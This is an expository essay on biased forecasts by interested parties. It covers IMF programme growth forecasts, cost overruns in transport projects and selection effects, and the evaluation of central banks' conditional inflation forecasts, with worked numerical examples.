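A forecaster that is independent of a government may still defer to it. *Fiscal forecast errors* examines 15 European countries from 1999 to 2007 and finds that international organisations forecast budgets no better than governments did, and that their forecasts were also politically distorted. It explains this with a model in which an outside agency tries to keep its forecast close to the government's. For example, an agency that expects a deficit of 3% might publish 2% because the ministry has said 1%. A reader who used the agency's figure to check the ministry's would then underestimate the ministry's optimism by half.

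Politicians can also manipulate an honest forecaster by choosing the question. Frankel describes how American politicians passed tax cuts with false expiry dates. The Congressional Budget Office then had to forecast a limited loss of revenue, while the politicians said publicly that they would extend the cuts. The forecast could be accurate about the law as written and still mislead, because the law's sponsors did not intend to let the cuts expire.

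### The IMF's forecasts for its own programmes

The IMF lends to countries in financial trouble that agree to adopt certain policies. Its staff forecast growth under each of these programmes, and a forecast of recovery helps justify the loan. The IMF also publishes forecasts for its other members, where it has much less at stake. Its forecasts therefore come closest to showing how one forecaster performs both on its own policies and on neutral questions, whereas the budget studies compare different forecasters or the same governments under different rules.

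Growth under IMF programmes has usually been slower than forecast. A 2021 evaluation by the IMF's Independent Evaluation Office found that in programmes using the Fund's ordinary loans, the median shortfall averaged 1.1 percentage points a year in the third to fifth years, enough to leave a country's output about 3% below forecast. First-year forecasts were too optimistic mainly in programmes for countries in crisis. In programmes using the Fund's cheaper loans for poor countries, the staff forecast a steady recovery over the first three years, but growth in the median programme improved slightly and then declined.

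The IMF Independent Evaluation Office reported in 2014 that the IMF's general forecasts for all member countries from 1990 to 2011, which are the neutral side of the comparison, also overpredicted growth on average. So the IMF's stake in its programmes cannot explain the whole shortfall of 1.1 points. But the general average includes the programme countries, which may account for some of the bias. The Evaluation Office's *The Quality of IMF Forecasts* notes that researchers disagree about whether the general forecasts are biased, partly because some researchers include programme countries and others leave them out.

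*IMF Forecasts in the Context of Program Countries* (Luna, 2014) found that between 2002 and 2011 the bias was statistically significant only for countries with exceptional access, those that borrowed more than the Fund's normal limits allow. The IMF has the most money and reputation at stake in these programmes, but they are also likely to involve the worst crises, and a forecaster with no stake might be too optimistic about those as well.

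Programme forecasts assume that the government will carry out the agreed policies. If it abandons them after a year, slow growth in the third year is little evidence of whether the forecast was right. The staff may also make an honest mistake about a policy's effect by underestimating how much spending cuts will slow the economy.

Some forecasts are meant to change the outcome. According to the IMF Independent Evaluation Office's *Forecasts in the Context of IMF-Supported Programs*, IMF staff and the country's authorities produce program forecasts together, and an upbeat forecast can encourage other creditors to lend. If they do, the extra loans may raise growth toward the forecast, and the recorded shortfall would then understate how optimistic the staff had been.

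Countries with an IMF programme differ from those without one in more than the forecaster's stake, so comparing their forecasts doesn't isolate the effect of that stake. A developer could change only who is asking by requesting the same growth forecast from an AI adviser twice, once for a neutral reader and once for a finance minister whose budget depends on it. The developer would still have to score both answers against the published growth figures, because the neutral forecast might have been too pessimistic and the minister's more accurate.

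### Promoters of large projects

The people who want a railway or bridge built often forecast its cost. In *Underestimating Costs in Public Works Projects*, Flyvbjerg, Holm and Buhl (2002) compared the estimates available when officials decided to build with the final costs of 258 transport projects worth $90 billion. The projects cost on average 28% more than estimated. They conclude that error cannot explain the pattern and that the best explanation is strategic misrepresentation, "that is, lying". They argue that honest mistakes would produce overestimates about as often as underestimates, and that planners would learn from them.

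A later account by Flyvbjerg and Bester puts more weight on honest optimism. Conversable Economist (2021), an economics blog, quotes their view that the root cause is planners' persistent tendency to underestimate the importance of things like geology, schedules and changes to a project's scope, even though they know such problems occur. Flyvbjerg and Bester also report that the types of project with the largest cost overruns tend to have the largest shortfalls in benefits.

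Both accounts assume that the original estimates were generally too low. But even if estimates are right on average, officials who choose the proposal with the lowest estimate tend to pick one whose cost was underestimated, just as a principal who follows the best forecast tends to pick an overrated option. Suppose a government wants one new railway and receives three proposals, each of which would actually cost $100 million. The engineers are honest, and each estimate is equally likely to be $70 million, $100 million or $130 million. If the government picks the lowest estimate, the results are as follows.

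| Estimate for the chosen proposal | How often | Result |
|---|---|---|
| $70 million | 70% | Overrun of $30 million |
| $100 million | 26% | On budget |
| $130 million | 4% | $30 million under budget |

The average estimate for the chosen proposal is $80 million, so a government that built many railways this way would spend 25% more than planned. Overruns would be far more common than savings, even though nobody had lied or been too optimistic. Experience would not help the engineers, since their estimates are already right on average. The same process can explain why overruns and disappointing benefits occur together. Officials who look for high benefits and low costs will tend to choose projects for which both estimates are too favourable, especially where costs and benefits are both hard to estimate.

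The example does not show that selection caused the overruns in the 258 projects. The effect requires real competition between proposals and large errors in the estimates, and many projects have no close rival. Selection also encourages the other two causes, dishonesty and optimism. If one of the three engineers always says $70 million for either reason, the government's chance of picking that engineer's proposal rises from one in three to about 70%. Over time, a government that chooses this way will mostly hire people who underestimate costs.

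Researchers cannot settle the dispute by checking the estimates for rejected projects, because nobody built those projects and they have no final costs. If selection alone were responsible, those estimates would be too high on average, by 10% in the railway example, whereas if planners were optimistic or dishonest about everything they proposed, the estimates for rejected projects would also be too low. Researchers can instead look at projects that had no competitor, or ask independent engineers to estimate the cost of a project before anyone decides whether to build it.

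Telling lies from optimism requires evidence of what the planners believed, not just the final cost. If a project costs $100 million, a planner who believed a $70 million estimate and one who invented it are both wrong by $30 million. Internal estimates that differ from the published ones would point to deception. Optimism would be more likely if the same planners were equally wrong about projects they had no reason to promote.

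### Central banks and the assumed interest rate

Central banks often forecast inflation and growth on the assumption that their own interest rate will stay where it is or follow some other fixed path. In *Efficient forecast tests for conditional policy forecasts*, Faust and Wright (2006) suggest that this may be because the staff do not want to predict the decisions of the policymakers they work for, or because the bank does not want to publish such predictions. In either case, the assumed path is not the one the bank expects.

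Suppose the staff forecast that inflation will be 4% in a year if the interest rate stays at 3%. The policymakers find this too high and raise the rate to 5%, and inflation turns out to be 2.4%. If each extra point on the interest rate lowers inflation by 0.8 points, the increase accounts for the whole 1.6-point gap. In that case the forecast was exactly right for a 3% rate, and it looks wrong only because the policymakers acted on it.

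A bad forecast can look good for the same reason. If the staff had forecast 2.4% inflation with an unchanged rate, and the policymakers had raised the rate to 5% anyway, the forecast would have matched the outcome. But it would have been wrong about the unchanged rate, which would have led to 4% inflation.

The gap between forecast and outcome therefore has two parts:

Forecast − outcome = β × (assumed rate − actual rate) + forecasting error

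Here β is the effect on inflation of a one-point increase in the interest rate, which is −0.8 in the example. The first part is −0.8 × (3 − 5) = 1.6, which accounts for the whole gap. Comparing the forecast directly with the outcome is reasonable only if the assumed rate was close to the actual one or the rate has little effect within the forecast period. Both conditions are more plausible a few weeks ahead than a year ahead. Epidemic scenarios have the same problem when vaccination or the virus differs from what the modellers assumed.

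Faust and Wright tested 85 forecasts made by US Federal Reserve staff between 1988 and 1999 and 22 made by the Bank of England between 1998 and 2003, all extending up to a year ahead. They asked whether information available at the time could have predicted the forecasters' errors. If it could, the forecasters had not made full use of what they knew.

Ignoring the assumed interest rate was misleading. For American inflation three quarters ahead, the forecast itself and a constant correction seemed to explain 26% of the squared error, which suggested that the staff could easily have done better. When Faust and Wright adjusted for the gap between the assumed rate and the rate that financial markets expected, the figure fell to 3%. The evidence that the forecasts could have been improved was still statistically strong, but the possible improvement was small. For American growth over the same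 period, the adjustment removed a source of noise and made the evidence of a fault clearer.

This adjustment assumes that the central bank and the markets expected the same interest rates, an assumption Faust and Wright consider too strong. Using a method without this assumption, they found no evidence against the British forecasts and only limited evidence against the American ones, mainly for growth in the current and next quarters. With so few British forecasts and such imprecise estimates, they could have missed a serious fault. They warn that if a bank relies on conditional forecasts, poor forecasting may go undetected for a long time.

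The method also cannot show whether a central bank understands the effects of its own policy. Two banks could both expect to raise their interest rate from 3% to 5%, and both correctly expect 2.4% inflation as a result. If the first believes each extra point lowers inflation by 0.8 points, it publishes a forecast of 4% inflation for an unchanged rate. If the second believes the effect is only 0.2 points, it publishes 2.8%. Faust and Wright estimate the effect each bank assumes, not the true effect, so both banks could pass the test over many forecasts. At most one is right about what would happen if the rate stayed at 3%, and policymakers who relied on the other could make a bad decision.

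Faust and Wright report that the Bank of England's forecasts assumed a constant interest rate but tended to show inflation returning to its target within two years. Taken literally, the forecasts implied that the Bank never expected to need to change its rate, yet it changed the rate often. The forecasts may have reflected what the Bank wanted to achieve, much as a government's budget forecast can be a target.

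Clark and McCracken (2015), in *Evaluating Conditional Forecasts from Vector Autoregressions*, note that central banks routinely publish conditional forecasts but that economists have done little work on how to evaluate them. They propose further tests for forecasts from statistical models. Many central-bank forecasts also depend heavily on staff judgement, which is harder to reconstruct afterwards.

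### Using the record to correct new forecasts

A principal who knows how optimistic earlier forecasts were can adjust the next one. If her finance ministry's three-year-ahead forecasts have typically overestimated the budget balance by 1.5% of GDP, and it now forecasts a deficit of 1%, she might plan for a deficit of 2.5%. This is sensible for a policy she has already chosen, as long as the ministry hasn't started exaggerating more to offset her correction.

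The correction is riskier when she is still choosing. Suppose the ministry forecasts a deficit of 1% for a tax cut, which it prefers, and 2% for a road-building plan. If it is equally optimistic about everything, the true figures are 2.5% and 3.5%, and the tax cut still has the smaller deficit. If it is optimistic only about the policy it prefers, the tax cut would still lead to a deficit of 2.5% but the roads to only 2%, and she would get the ranking wrong by correcting both forecasts equally. A long record of adopted budgets could look the same in both cases, because it contains no outcomes for the budgets that the government rejected.

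She would have a similar problem with the three railway proposals. Chosen projects cost 25% more than their estimates, but adding 25% to every new estimate would make the average estimate $125 million for railways that cost $100 million. The proposals would stay in the same order, so the correction would not change which one she chose, but it could lead her to build none of them.
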